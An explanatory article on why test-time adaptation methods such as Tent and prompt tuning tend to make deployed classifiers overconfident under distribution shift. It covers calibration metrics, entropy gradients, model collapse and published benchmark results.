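# Why test-time adaptation miscalibrates deployed models, and why calibration fixed in advance fails under distribution shift

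## What are calibration and test-time adaptation?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one class from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers also give a probability for the class they choose. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the model is right. Test-time adaptation (TTA) changes a deployed model, or its prediction rule, during use. The changes draw on the unlabelled data the model receives and are meant to keep it accurate when conditions differ from those of training. Combining the two is difficult because the usual calibration methods assume a fixed model or a static data distribution (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*), and neither holds when a model adapts in a changing environment.

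### From raw scores to confidence

Suppose a camera system classifies road users as pedestrians, cyclists or cars. For each image, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can take any value. Let the logits for one image be 2, 1 and 0.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here the three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model predicts "pedestrian". Its confidence, meaning the probability of the class it predicts, is 66.5%.

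Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all classes. With natural logarithms, the example has an entropy of 0.83. Three equal probabilities would give the maximum of 1.10, and complete certainty would give 0.

Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged, but confidence rises to 86.7% and entropy falls to 0.44. Confidence can therefore rise without any new evidence about the image, just because the logits are scaled up.

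### Measuring calibration

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definitions. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For example, of 100 predictions at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. The paper illustrates why this is useful with a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic system, which should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both arrangements work only if low-confidence predictions are often wrong.

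A finite test set has too few predictions at exactly 80% confidence to check the definition directly. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the bars reach the diagonal, and if it is overconfident, they fall below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may reflect only a handful of cases.

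Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin and averages these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Out of 100 predictions, a model makes 60 at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 80%. It makes the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 60%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

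ECE uses absolute gaps, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends on the choice of bins; Guo and colleagues used 15. A model can also have a low ECE even when its confidence is of little use. The model above is right 72 times in 100. If it attached 72% confidence to every prediction, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer separate the safer predictions from the riskier ones.

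For this reason, researchers often report two further scores, which use the probability of the true class and need no bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class, usually averaged over the test set. If the road user in the example is a pedestrian, doubling the logits lowers the NLL from 0.41 to 0.14. If it is a car, doubling them raises the NLL from 2.41 to 4.14. The extra confidence therefore reduces the NLL by 0.26 when the model is right and increases it by 1.74 when the model is wrong.

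The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). The original example scores 0.18 if the true class is pedestrian and 1.33 if it is car. The Brier score for one prediction cannot exceed 2, whereas NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an NLL average. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports both scores alongside ECE to check that its findings do not depend on one metric.

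Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions even without adaptation. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the same test images got worse. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. Guo and colleagues also found more miscalibration in deeper and wider networks and in networks with batch normalization, though they do not claim to have established the cause. Batch normalization is relevant here because the best-known adaptation method changes the batch normalization layers.

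### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common correction, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). It divides all logits by one positive number, T, before the softmax. A T of 1 changes nothing. A T above 1 pulls the logits together, which lowers confidence and raises entropy. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and confidence drops from 66.5% to 50.6%. A T below 1 has the opposite effect, and doubling the logits, as in the earlier example, is the same as setting T to 0.5. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

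To find T, an engineer collects labelled examples that the network did not train on and picks the value with the lowest NLL. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so T is typically above 1. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. On a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE started at only 0.85%, temperature scaling raised it slightly, to 0.91%.

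A single temperature cannot always correct every confidence level at once. If the hand-worked example is a two-class problem, a temperature of about 1.59 lowers the 90% predictions to 80%, which matches their accuracy. But it also lowers the 60% predictions, which were already calibrated, to about 56%. ECE therefore falls only from 6% to about 1.5%.

Temperature scaling is the leading example of a static calibrator, a correction that the user fits once and then leaves unchanged. Guo and colleagues state that the labelled examples used to fit it must come from the same distribution as the later test data. In deployment, a fixed temperature T can become wrong because both the data and an adapting model may change after it was fitted.

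### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the statistical relationship between the input x and its class y changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each class given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must then classify cartoons of them. Fog, snow and a new camera similarly change the inputs to a driving system.

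Label shift changes how common each class is, p(y), but not the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y). In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that it arises naturally in medical screening and fraud detection, and that real shifts often combine both kinds.

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists two more kinds of shift. In conditional shift, the make-up of a class changes, for instance when the "car" class is mostly sedans in training but mostly trucks in use. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, as when road-surface features that meant "safe" in dry weather mean "unsafe" in the wet. Pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so a model that receives only inputs can't detect it or adapt to it.

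Shifts also differ in how they run over time. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) distinguishes four settings for the stream, the sequence of test data that a deployed model receives:

- one fixed shift, with well-mixed data;
- a shift that drifts from one condition to the next;
- one fixed shift, but with a few classes dominating each batch;
- drift and dominating classes together.

Some classes normally dominate when data arrive in their natural order. For example, consecutive frames from a car's camera mostly contain the same kinds of object. Maharana and colleagues also distinguish abrupt changes from gradual ones and describe streams in which earlier conditions return, in a fixed order or not.

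Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from a narrower range of shifts than this. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions (types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion), each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. The corruptions change how an image looks but not its correct label, so these benchmarks represent nearly pure covariate shift. *Tempora* (2026), which studies adaptation under time limits, confirms that the field mostly tests its methods on shifts of this type. In the usual test of continual adaptation, the 15 corruptions follow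 one another abruptly, with 10,000 images of each for the CIFAR sets and 5,000 for ImageNet-C. Results from such tests may not carry over to label shift or to real weather.

### How a model adapts during use

Much of the field builds on Tent, short for "test entropy" (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which adapts a model using only the model's own parameters and the incoming test data. Labels are absent because the system has to answer before anybody could collect and annotate the new data. The training data may be unavailable for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or commercial interest, and processing them again during use may take too much computation. Tent works on a finished model, whereas test-time training, an older approach that also needs no labels during use, requires an additional training task from the outset.

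It does so through the normalization layers. A network computes many features of an image, each in its own channel. A normalization layer subtracts the channel's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ, and adds an offset β. Normally, all four values come from training.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in clear weather, and fog lowers these to 0.8 and 0.4. A value of 1.2 is high for a foggy image. With the clear-weather statistics, the layer normalizes it to −0.8, which later layers process as a low value. With the foggy-image statistics, the layer normalizes it to +1.0.

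Before deployment, Tent discards the training means and standard deviations and freezes every parameter except the scales and offsets, which make up less than 1% of the total.

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives. Wang and colleagues used 64 at a time for ImageNet and 128 for the smaller data sets.
2. The images pass through the network. At each normalization layer Tent computes the mean and standard deviation of every channel afresh from this batch.
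3. The softmax produces probabilities, and the system issues its predictions.
4. Tent computes the entropy of these predictions over the batch.
5. It calculates how the entropy would respond to a small change in each scale and offset, and moves each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
6. The next batch passes through the changed model.

The new statistics therefore apply to the current batch, while the new scales and offsets take effect from the next batch. The procedure uses no labels.

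Wang and colleagues expected lower entropy to help because they had observed that predictions with low entropy are more often correct and that stronger corruption goes along with higher entropy. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives a related reason, that many shifts mainly reduce a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) considers the original intuition only partly true. A model can also minimize entropy on a single image by giving the top class a probability of 1, whatever the image shows. Tent guards against this shortcut by making all images in a batch share the same scales and offsets. This does not tie confidence to accuracy, as *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) notes, and the entropy of a wrong prediction can fall just as easily as that of a right one.

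The gains in accuracy are considerable. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the source model (the model as trained, before any adaptation) misclassified 40.8% of the images. New normalization statistics alone reduced this to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%. For CIFAR-100-C the figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Most of the improvement came from the new statistics, and the entropy step contributed another 3.0 and 5.3 points. On ImageNet-C, over all severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new statistics alone. But Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers.

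Niu and colleagues describe later methods, some of which update the whole network while others leave its weights unchanged. Those that leave the weights unchanged may store typical features of each class from the test data and compare new inputs with them. For a vision-language model, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, they may adjust the text prompt.

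Operators must also decide how long a change should last. They can restore the source model after each input or each new condition, which limits how long a bad update lasts, or carry all changes forward, which keeps useful changes but also accumulates errors. Press and colleagues tested Tent over long runs, letting it adapt for 50,000 steps on various corrupted image sets. Accuracy first rose and later fell, and the turning point varied with the data.

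## Why does adaptation raise confidence faster than accuracy?

Entropy minimization, the objective of Tent and many later methods, uses only the model's own probabilities, so the true class does not affect the updates. Adaptation therefore tends to raise confidence in both right and wrong predictions, but accuracy improves only when a prediction changes from wrong to right.

### The entropy gradient

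The gradient of the entropy gives the rate at which entropy changes when one logit increases slightly. For the logit z of class k it is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

where p_k is the probability of class k and H is the entropy of the whole prediction. Entropy minimization moves against this gradient. It raises the logit of any class whose probability exceeds e^(−H) and lowers the logits of the others. The most probable class always exceeds this threshold, unless all classes are equally probable. The reason is that H is a weighted average of −log p over the classes, and an average of unequal values is larger than the smallest of them. Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove that the top logit also rises more than any other.

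In the earlier example, with probabilities of 66.5% for pedestrian, 24.5% for cyclist and 9.0% for car, the threshold is 43.5%, so only "pedestrian" lies above it. A step of size 1 raises the pedestrian logit by 0.28 and lowers the other two by 0.14 each, which increases confidence to 75.2%. The step would be the same if the image showed a car, and the probability of the true class would then drop from 9.0% to 6.7%.

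*Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) argues that when a photograph has several correct labels, entropy minimization benefits only the most probable one. The formula allows some exceptions. With probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, the threshold is 36%, so the second logit also rises, though by less than half as much as the first.

The formula is simpler with two classes. Let m be the margin, the first class's logit minus the second's, and let p be the probability of the first class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to m is −m p(1 − p). At a margin of 2, the model is 88% confident in the first class and the derivative is −0.21, so a descent step increases the margin. At a margin of −2, the model is 88% confident in the second class and the derivative is +0.21, so the step pushes the margin further below zero. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation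 to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) states as a lemma that two-class entropy depends on the size of the margin and not on its sign. Entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish two models that are equally confident but give opposite labels to some of the images.

Training on labels usually minimizes NLL, whose derivative with respect to the margin is −(1 − p) for a correct prediction and +p for a wrong one. At 88% confidence these are −0.12 and +0.88, so one error outweighs about seven correct predictions. If a share a of many predictions with confidence p is correct, the average derivative is p − a. Labelled updates therefore raise confidence when it is below accuracy, lower it when it is above, and stop changing it when the two are equal. The entropy derivative doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct. It is negative at every positive margin, so minimizing entropy keeps raising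 confidence towards 100%. The derivative is largest in magnitude at about 82% confidence and shrinks towards zero as confidence approaches 100%.

These results hold for the logits of a single image. Tent changes logits only indirectly, through scales and offsets that all images share. A small enough step lowers the average entropy of the batch, but the top logit of a particular image may still fall. We therefore need measurements to tell whether confidence rises on wrong predictions in practice.

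*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measures how test-time prompt tuning (TPT), a method for vision-language models, changes the entropy of correct and incorrect predictions. For each image, TPT makes altered copies, keeps those with low-entropy predictions, averages their probabilities and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of this average. Entropy fell by 0.50 on average for correct predictions and by 0.44 for incorrect ones. On DTD, a set of texture photographs, the wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 60.9%. TPT also controls its final confidence less directly than Tent does, because that confidence comes from the original image while the loss is computed on the copies. The copies and the original favoured different classes for 20.9% of the images.

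Adaptation can raise confidence faster on more heavily corrupted images, where a model usually makes more errors. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that entropy minimization raised confidence at every severity of corruption, and faster at higher severities.

### Sharpening without a new prediction

Sharpening is a rise in confidence, whether or not the predicted class changes. The simplest way to produce it is to lower the temperature, which multiplies all logits by the same constant greater than 1 and leaves every prediction unchanged. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this strictly raises confidence and lowers entropy for any logits that are not all equal. With two classes, for example, multiplying the logits by 1.5 widens a margin of 2 to 3 and raises confidence from 88% to 95%. If 88 of 100 such predictions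 were correct before, 88 are still correct afterwards, so a calibrated model has become overconfident by 7 points even though its entropy loss has fallen.

Entropy reaches its minimum of zero when a model gives every prediction a confidence of 100%. All predictions then fall into the top confidence bin, so ECE is the gap between 100% and the accuracy, which is the error rate. If Tent's run on CIFAR-100-C, which had an error of 37.3%, continued to zero entropy with no change in accuracy, its ECE would also be 37.3%. NLL would be infinite, because the true class of each misclassified image would have a probability of zero. Ordinary runs stop well short of this point, but every reduction in entropy brings a model closer to it.

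Researchers disagree on whether adapting networks enlarge their logits. Press and colleagues describe a toy problem in which growing logits make entropy minimization fail, but say this does not happen in most test-time settings because the last layer stays frozen. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured rapid logit growth when Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet images with the heaviest artificial snow. Logits can grow even with a frozen last layer, because the trainable scales in earlier layers can enlarge the features that enter it. The measurement is stronger evidence than the remark, though it covers only one network and one corruption.

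Longer features do not raise confidence in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, because it computes its logits from the angles between image and text features and divides them by a fixed temperature. To sharpen a CLIP prediction, adaptation must change the angles or add something to the logits. The scaling argument therefore proves that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy, but it does not describe how every method raises confidence.

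### A direct test on ImageNet-A

Jiang and colleagues isolated sharpening by comparing each adapted prediction with unadapted CLIP's prediction for the same image. They used ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that mislead ImageNet classifiers, and separated out the images whose predicted class stayed the same. Accuracy on these images cannot change, so any change in calibration must come from confidence alone.

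The four methods tested were TPT; TPS, which shifts the reference features of the classes; DPE, which updates reference features for both images and text; and TDA, which stores features of earlier test images and uses them to refine later predictions. The last column of the table is calculated from the overall accuracy figures. For example, TPT raised overall accuracy from 47.8% to 52.0%. This 4.2-point gain came entirely from the 17.1% of images whose predicted class changed, so accuracy on those images rose by about 24 points.

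| Method | Images with the same predicted class | Rise in confidence on these (points) | Rise in ECE on these (points) | Net accuracy gain on the other images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | 12.9 | 10.5 | 24 |
| TPS | 65.9% | 29.7 | 20.3 | 31 |
| TDA | 89.9% | 8.8 | 8.6 | 12 |
| DPE | 61.2% | 29.5 | 19.2 | 26 |

On most images, then, adaptation raised confidence by 9 to 30 points without improving accuracy. This is the clearest evidence that sharpening alone can damage calibration. The entropy gradient is not the only cause, because TDA leaves the model's weights unchanged and takes no gradient step.

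For every method, ECE rose by less than confidence. This can happen only if unadapted CLIP was underconfident in at least some confidence bins, so that part of the increase in confidence closed an existing gap with accuracy. For TPS and DPE the difference is about 10 points, so a substantial part of the increase did not worsen calibration.

The entire accuracy gain comes from images whose predicted class changed, but these images do not necessarily bring confidence back in line with accuracy. On all of ImageNet-A, ECE rose by 26 points under TPS and 27 under DPE, more than on the unchanged predictions alone. This suggests that the new predictions were also overconfident, despite their better accuracy. Under TPT and TDA, ECE rose less on the whole set than on the unchanged predictions. These comparisons are only suggestive, because opposite errors can cancel within a bin, so ECE does not add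 up exactly across subsets.

Jiang and colleagues also grouped all the ImageNet-A images, including those whose predicted class had changed, by how much their entropy had changed. Among images whose entropy had fallen, larger falls were associated with confidence gains that exceeded accuracy gains by more, for every method. They found no consistent relation among the remaining images. The result is a correlation, but it extends the pattern to predictions that adaptation had changed.

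Sharpening can also improve calibration. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, unadapted CLIP's accuracy was higher than its confidence. DPE raised the confidence and cut ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%. This is expected from the two-class derivatives, because entropy minimization and labelled training both raise confidence while it is below accuracy. Once confidence exceeds accuracy, they push in opposite directions, and that point can't be identified from the entropy.

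### The two phases of entropy minimization

Accuracy does rise at first, which needs a separate explanation. The original intuition behind Tent was that confident predictions are mostly correct and worth strengthening. In 2024, Press and colleagues tested this by removing the correct predictions. They took ImageNet images with moderate artificial noise, split them into adaptation and evaluation sets, and ran Tent for 1,000 steps.

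Accuracy on the evaluation images rose by 12.38 points when the model adapted to all available images. It still rose by 10.50 points without the images that the source model had initially classified correctly, and by 7.88 points without any image whose true class was among the model's ten most likely. The initially correct images made up 45% of the data and had much lower entropy than the average (1.85 against 2.84). The model could thus improve by adapting only to images it had got wrong, so the benefit must come from features that all images share, and not simply from reinforcing correct answers.

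Press and colleagues looked for an explanation in the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents each image. In their 50,000-step runs, they followed images from 16 broad classes. They measured how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far the cluster centres lay from the average embeddings of the same classes in clean ImageNet images.

The clusters of test images became tighter in over 98% of cases in both phases. In the first phase, they stayed close to the clean classes, and accuracy rose more where the clustering improved more (a correlation of 0.70). In the second phase, they drifted away from the clean classes, and accuracy fell more where they drifted further (a correlation of −0.79).

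One would expect tight, well-separated clusters when a model makes confident predictions, and here they did not reveal that accuracy had started to fall. Press and colleagues did not measure calibration in this experiment, but two other groups tracked confidence or calibration during adaptation. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on ImageNet images with heavy snow. Accuracy rose briefly and then dropped, while the model's uncertainty fell quickly. Nam and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C with a single type of noise, and calibration error rose steadily to three times its initial value. The noise never changed, so a change in the corruption cannot explain the increase.

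The two-phase account describes what happens but does not prove that it must happen. It also does not explain why the clusters drift. Two years later, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical imaging, still calls the mechanisms behind success and failure poorly understood.

Clustering can only help if the same classes keep returning. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that they don't in multiple-choice questions about images, where confidence in answer A on one question is no evidence about answer A on the next. The paper found that the confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a language model that also accepts images, only weakly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It did not run entropy minimization on the model, but such a weak relation suggests that sharpening would mostly add confidence to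 answers whether or not they were right.

### From confident errors to collapse

In a long run, adaptation can cause a worse failure than overconfidence by lowering accuracy too. This happens because the model learns from its own predictions. Suppose it labels a cyclist in fog "pedestrian" with 80% confidence. The update strengthens the features that favoured "pedestrian" in that image. Because all images share the adapted parameters, the model becomes more likely to give the next cyclist in fog the same wrong label, with higher confidence, and that prediction produces another update in the same direction. The updates from a single image shrink as confidence approaches 100%, but a stream keeps supplying new images on which the model is still only moderately confident.

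The composition of the batch affects which class gains from this. Suppose a model chooses between pedestrian and cyclist with 73% confidence on every image (a margin of 1 either way) and predicts "pedestrian" for 60% of the batch. Adaptation can change only one shared offset, which is added to every margin. Images predicted to be pedestrians push the offset up, and images predicted to be cyclists push it down. The offset rises, with a net force of 0.04, because there are more pedestrian predictions.

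As the offset grows, the pedestrian images move towards the confidence at which the push is strongest, while the cyclist images become less certain and lose influence. By the time the offset reaches 1, the force has tripled to 0.13 and the cyclist images are about to be labelled as pedestrians. Soon the model labels everything as a pedestrian. If every image starts at 95% confidence instead, the cyclist images gain influence as their confidence drops, the offset stops at about 0.36, and no prediction changes. A real network has thousands of adjustable scales and offsets, so this is only an illustration, but it agrees with Chen and colleagues' observation that collapse is a greater risk for weaker source models and more difficult data.

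An adapting model has collapsed when it predicts the same few classes regardless of the input. Tent's shared parameters do not prevent collapse, because one set of offsets can favour the same class for every image. Entropy is then close to zero and confidence close to 100%. If there are ten equally common classes and the model always predicts the same one, accuracy is 10% and the calibration gap is about 90 points.

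The problem gets worse when a few classes dominate each batch, because most of the gradient then comes from those classes. Imbalance also affects methods that compute normalization statistics from the batch, as Tent does. If a batch is full of cars, its statistics reflect cars as well as the weather, so the layer subtracts part of what distinguishes a car. Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence on class imbalance. They inserted a small extra layer that can absorb simple shortcuts to low entropy, and it moved faster and further from its starting point as the stream became more imbalanced.

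Kang and Guo supply proofs for part of the path to collapse in vision-language models. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike. If all the features in a batch lie within a distance ε of one common direction, and one class leads every other by a margin ρ of more than 2ε in that direction, then every image ranks this class first. Its average probability over the batch is at least

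1 − (K − 1) e^(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

where K is the number of classes and τ the model's fixed temperature. With ten classes, ρ = 0.06, ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.01, this gives at least 84%. With 1,000 classes and the same values, the bound is negative and says nothing. Many classes therefore require a larger lead or tighter compression before the result applies.

Their other proposition is that if the model ranks the same class first for every image in such a batch, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the average entropy. This lower bound is 44% at an average entropy of 0.83, 90% at 0.1, and 99% at 0.01. As entropy minimization pushes L toward zero, the average probability of that class must approach 100%.

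The proposition makes the strong assumption that every image in the batch already has the same top class. As far as accuracy is concerned, the predictions have already collapsed by then, and Kang and Guo prove that the probabilities then collapse onto that class too. They rely on experiments to show how a mild preference for one class becomes unanimous across the batch. In those experiments, entropy minimization led to collapse on nearly all of the seven vision-language models they tested. Maharana and colleagues also cite LCoTTA (2025), which shows both in theory and in experiments that entropy minimization can have degenerate solutions.

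Other experiments tracked models as they approached collapse. In the snow experiment by Chen and colleagues, the logits grew, and the component shared by all images made up more and more of them, until the model collapsed. Their network computed normalization statistics separately for each image, so distorted batch statistics cannot have been the cause. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) followed ETA, an adaptation method that leaves out unreliable images, through a long stream of changing corruptions. As the model neared collapse, it gave increasingly large logits to a small set of classes. The correlation between the concentration of its predictions and its accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. This was still 0.77 after the largest 10% of logits were removed, so a few extreme values do not explain the correlation.

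When Zhang and colleagues used Tent to adapt only to low-entropy images, discarding various shares of the most uncertain ones, accuracy still rose and then fell. Confident errors have low entropy, so they pass this filter. The filter may also discard useful images, since Press and colleagues found that adaptation worked almost as well without the images the model had initially classified correctly, which were on average the more certain ones.

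## Is an adapted model worse calibrated than an unadapted one?

Adaptation improved calibration in some published experiments and worsened it in others. Tent more than halved the calibration error of several image classifiers on corrupted photographs, while nearly every method tested on CLIP increased CLIP's calibration error. The experiments differ in how well calibrated the model was at the start, how much accuracy it could gain, and how far it was adapted.

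A model is overconfident on average when the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy (confidence minus accuracy) is positive. Adaptation changes this gap by the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy. ECE is at least as large as the gap's absolute value, and it can be larger because overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another cancel in the gap but not in ECE.

Suppose adaptation raises accuracy by 5 points and confidence by 12, so confidence minus accuracy rises by 7 points. A calibrated model becomes overconfident by 7 points, and a model that was already overconfident by 15 points becomes overconfident by 22. But a model that was underconfident by 10 points ends up underconfident by only 3, so the same update improves its calibration.

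### Large improvements from a poor start

Kim and colleagues ran Tent, EATA, SAR and ROID on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, using a ResNet-50 and 10,000 images per corruption. They restored the source model before each new corruption. EATA skips unreliable images and limits changes to important parameters. SAR filters out unreliable images and unstable updates. ROID averages the weights of several versions of the model and also uses other measures.

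| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.9% | 33.2% | 15.4% | 5.22 |
| Tent | 36.6% | 40.9% | 4.8% | 3.25 |
| SAR | 36.7% | 39.4% | 3.6% | 3.25 |
| EATA | 40.0% | 45.1% | 5.5% | 2.98 |
| ROID | 44.9% | 52.3% | 7.6% | 2.65 |

Tent raised confidence by 8 points, but accuracy rose by 19, so the gap between them shrank from 15 points to 4. On CIFAR-100-C, with a ResNeXt network, average confidence stayed at 74.6% while accuracy climbed from 53.6% to 67.8%, and ECE fell from 21.1% to 6.9%. On both data sets, ROID had the best accuracy and NLL of the four methods, but also the highest ECE.

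In single runs on ImageNet images with heavy snow, Tent improved the calibration of four networks that started with an ECE between 22% and 25%. Accuracy rose by 21 to 23 points in all four. In three of them, confidence rose by 3 to 4 points and ECE fell to between 4.0% and 5.5%. In the fourth, a VGG-19, confidence rose by 9 points and ECE fell to 11.2%.

Adaptation can improve a model's calibration and still leave it badly calibrated. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, Tent cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 22.4% to 16.9% and raised accuracy only from 23.8% to 28.2%.

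Entropy minimization tends to raise confidence faster than accuracy, yet calibration improved in these results. This is probably in large part because Tent also replaces the normalization statistics, a change that produced most of its original accuracy gain on the CIFAR sets. Kim and colleagues did not report a model with new statistics and no entropy step, so we can't tell from their figures how much each change contributed.

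### How much depends on the baseline

In a separate comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, Kim and colleagues' paper reports an ECE of only 5.8% for the unadapted ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The model's accuracy is 20.8%, 3 points higher than in the main comparison, and its mean confidence is 22.5%, 11 points lower. These figures come from a single run, and the paper does not explain why they differ from those in the main comparison.

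Against this baseline, Tent's 4.8% would be an improvement of 1 percentage point instead of 10.6. EATA's 5.5% would be about the same as no adaptation, and ROID's 7.6% would be worse. These differences are not valid measurements, because the two comparisons may use different set-ups. Kim and colleagues' own method, for example, has an ECE of 3.6% in the main comparison and 5.1% in the other. Still, the claim that Tent cuts calibration error by two thirds depends as much on the particular starting model as on Tent.

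A well-calibrated model has more room to get worse and less room to improve, because ECE cannot fall below zero. A model that starts at 2% can improve by at most 2 points, while one that starts at 20% can improve by up to 20. In an overconfident model, a large gain in accuracy can also narrow the existing gap between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model stays calibrated only if accuracy and confidence rise by the same amount, which the entropy objective does not enforce.

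Adaptation can leave a model either overconfident or underconfident. The better-calibrated ResNet-50 started with a gap of less than 2 points. Kim and colleagues' method raised its accuracy by 16 points and its confidence by 11, which left it underconfident by 4 points. In the main comparison, Tent raised accuracy by 19 points and confidence by 8. The same changes would have left a perfectly calibrated model underconfident by 11 points.

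### What further adaptation adds

Comparing weaker with stronger adaptation avoids the problem of the unadapted baseline. Kim and colleagues doubled Tent's entropy loss on a ResNet-34 tested on ImageNet-C, and averaged the results over three runs. Ordinary Tent raised accuracy from 18.4% to 34.2% and lowered ECE from 19.0% to 6.4%. Doubling the loss raised accuracy by another 2.4 points and confidence by 3.4 points, and ECE rose to 7.3%. This 0.9-point increase is several times the variation between runs. In this one experiment, adaptation greatly improved calibration, but stronger adaptation reversed some of that improvement.

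The number of updates has a similar effect. In a test with time limits, batches arrive at a constant rate, so a slow method adapts on only some of them. Kim and colleagues compared Tent under this limit with Tent adapting on every batch, using ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

- On ImageNet-C, the extra updates raised accuracy from 39.0% to 42.7%, confidence from 44.4% to 52.0%, and ECE from 5.7% to 9.4%.
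- On ImageNet-R, they raised accuracy by only 1.1 points and confidence by 4.3, and ECE went from 13.3% to 16.5%.

Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they increased the weight of one of the two entropy terms in their own loss from 0 to 2 in a five-step sweep. Accuracy and ECE both rose at every step on both datasets, with ECE going from 3.8% to 5.2% on CIFAR-100-C and from 3.3% to 4.0% on ImageNet-C.

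Nam and colleagues found that calibration error tripled under Tent, but they measured the increase from an early stage of the same run, not from the unadapted model. Tent computes new normalization statistics from the first batch, so that early stage probably already included most of their benefit. The later increase came mainly from repeated entropy-minimization steps.

Calibration can worsen during adaptation even when a method shows large improvements on ImageNet-C. Suppose an unadapted model has an ECE of 20%, and a Tent run starts at 3% and ends at 9%. Tent's average ECE over the run is far lower than the unadapted model's, even though it tripled from start to finish. An operator who checks calibration only during the first hour would miss this increase.

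Calibration can also deteriorate much more. Kim and colleagues tested Tent on a stream in which conditions changed and consecutive images were related. Accuracy ended at 14.8% with a mean confidence of 96.8%, so ECE was 82%. They give no figure for the unadapted model, but to have as high an ECE, it would have to be almost as confident and almost as often wrong. RoTTA, which was designed for such streams, reached 74.9% accuracy with an ECE of 8.4%.

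### Vision-language models

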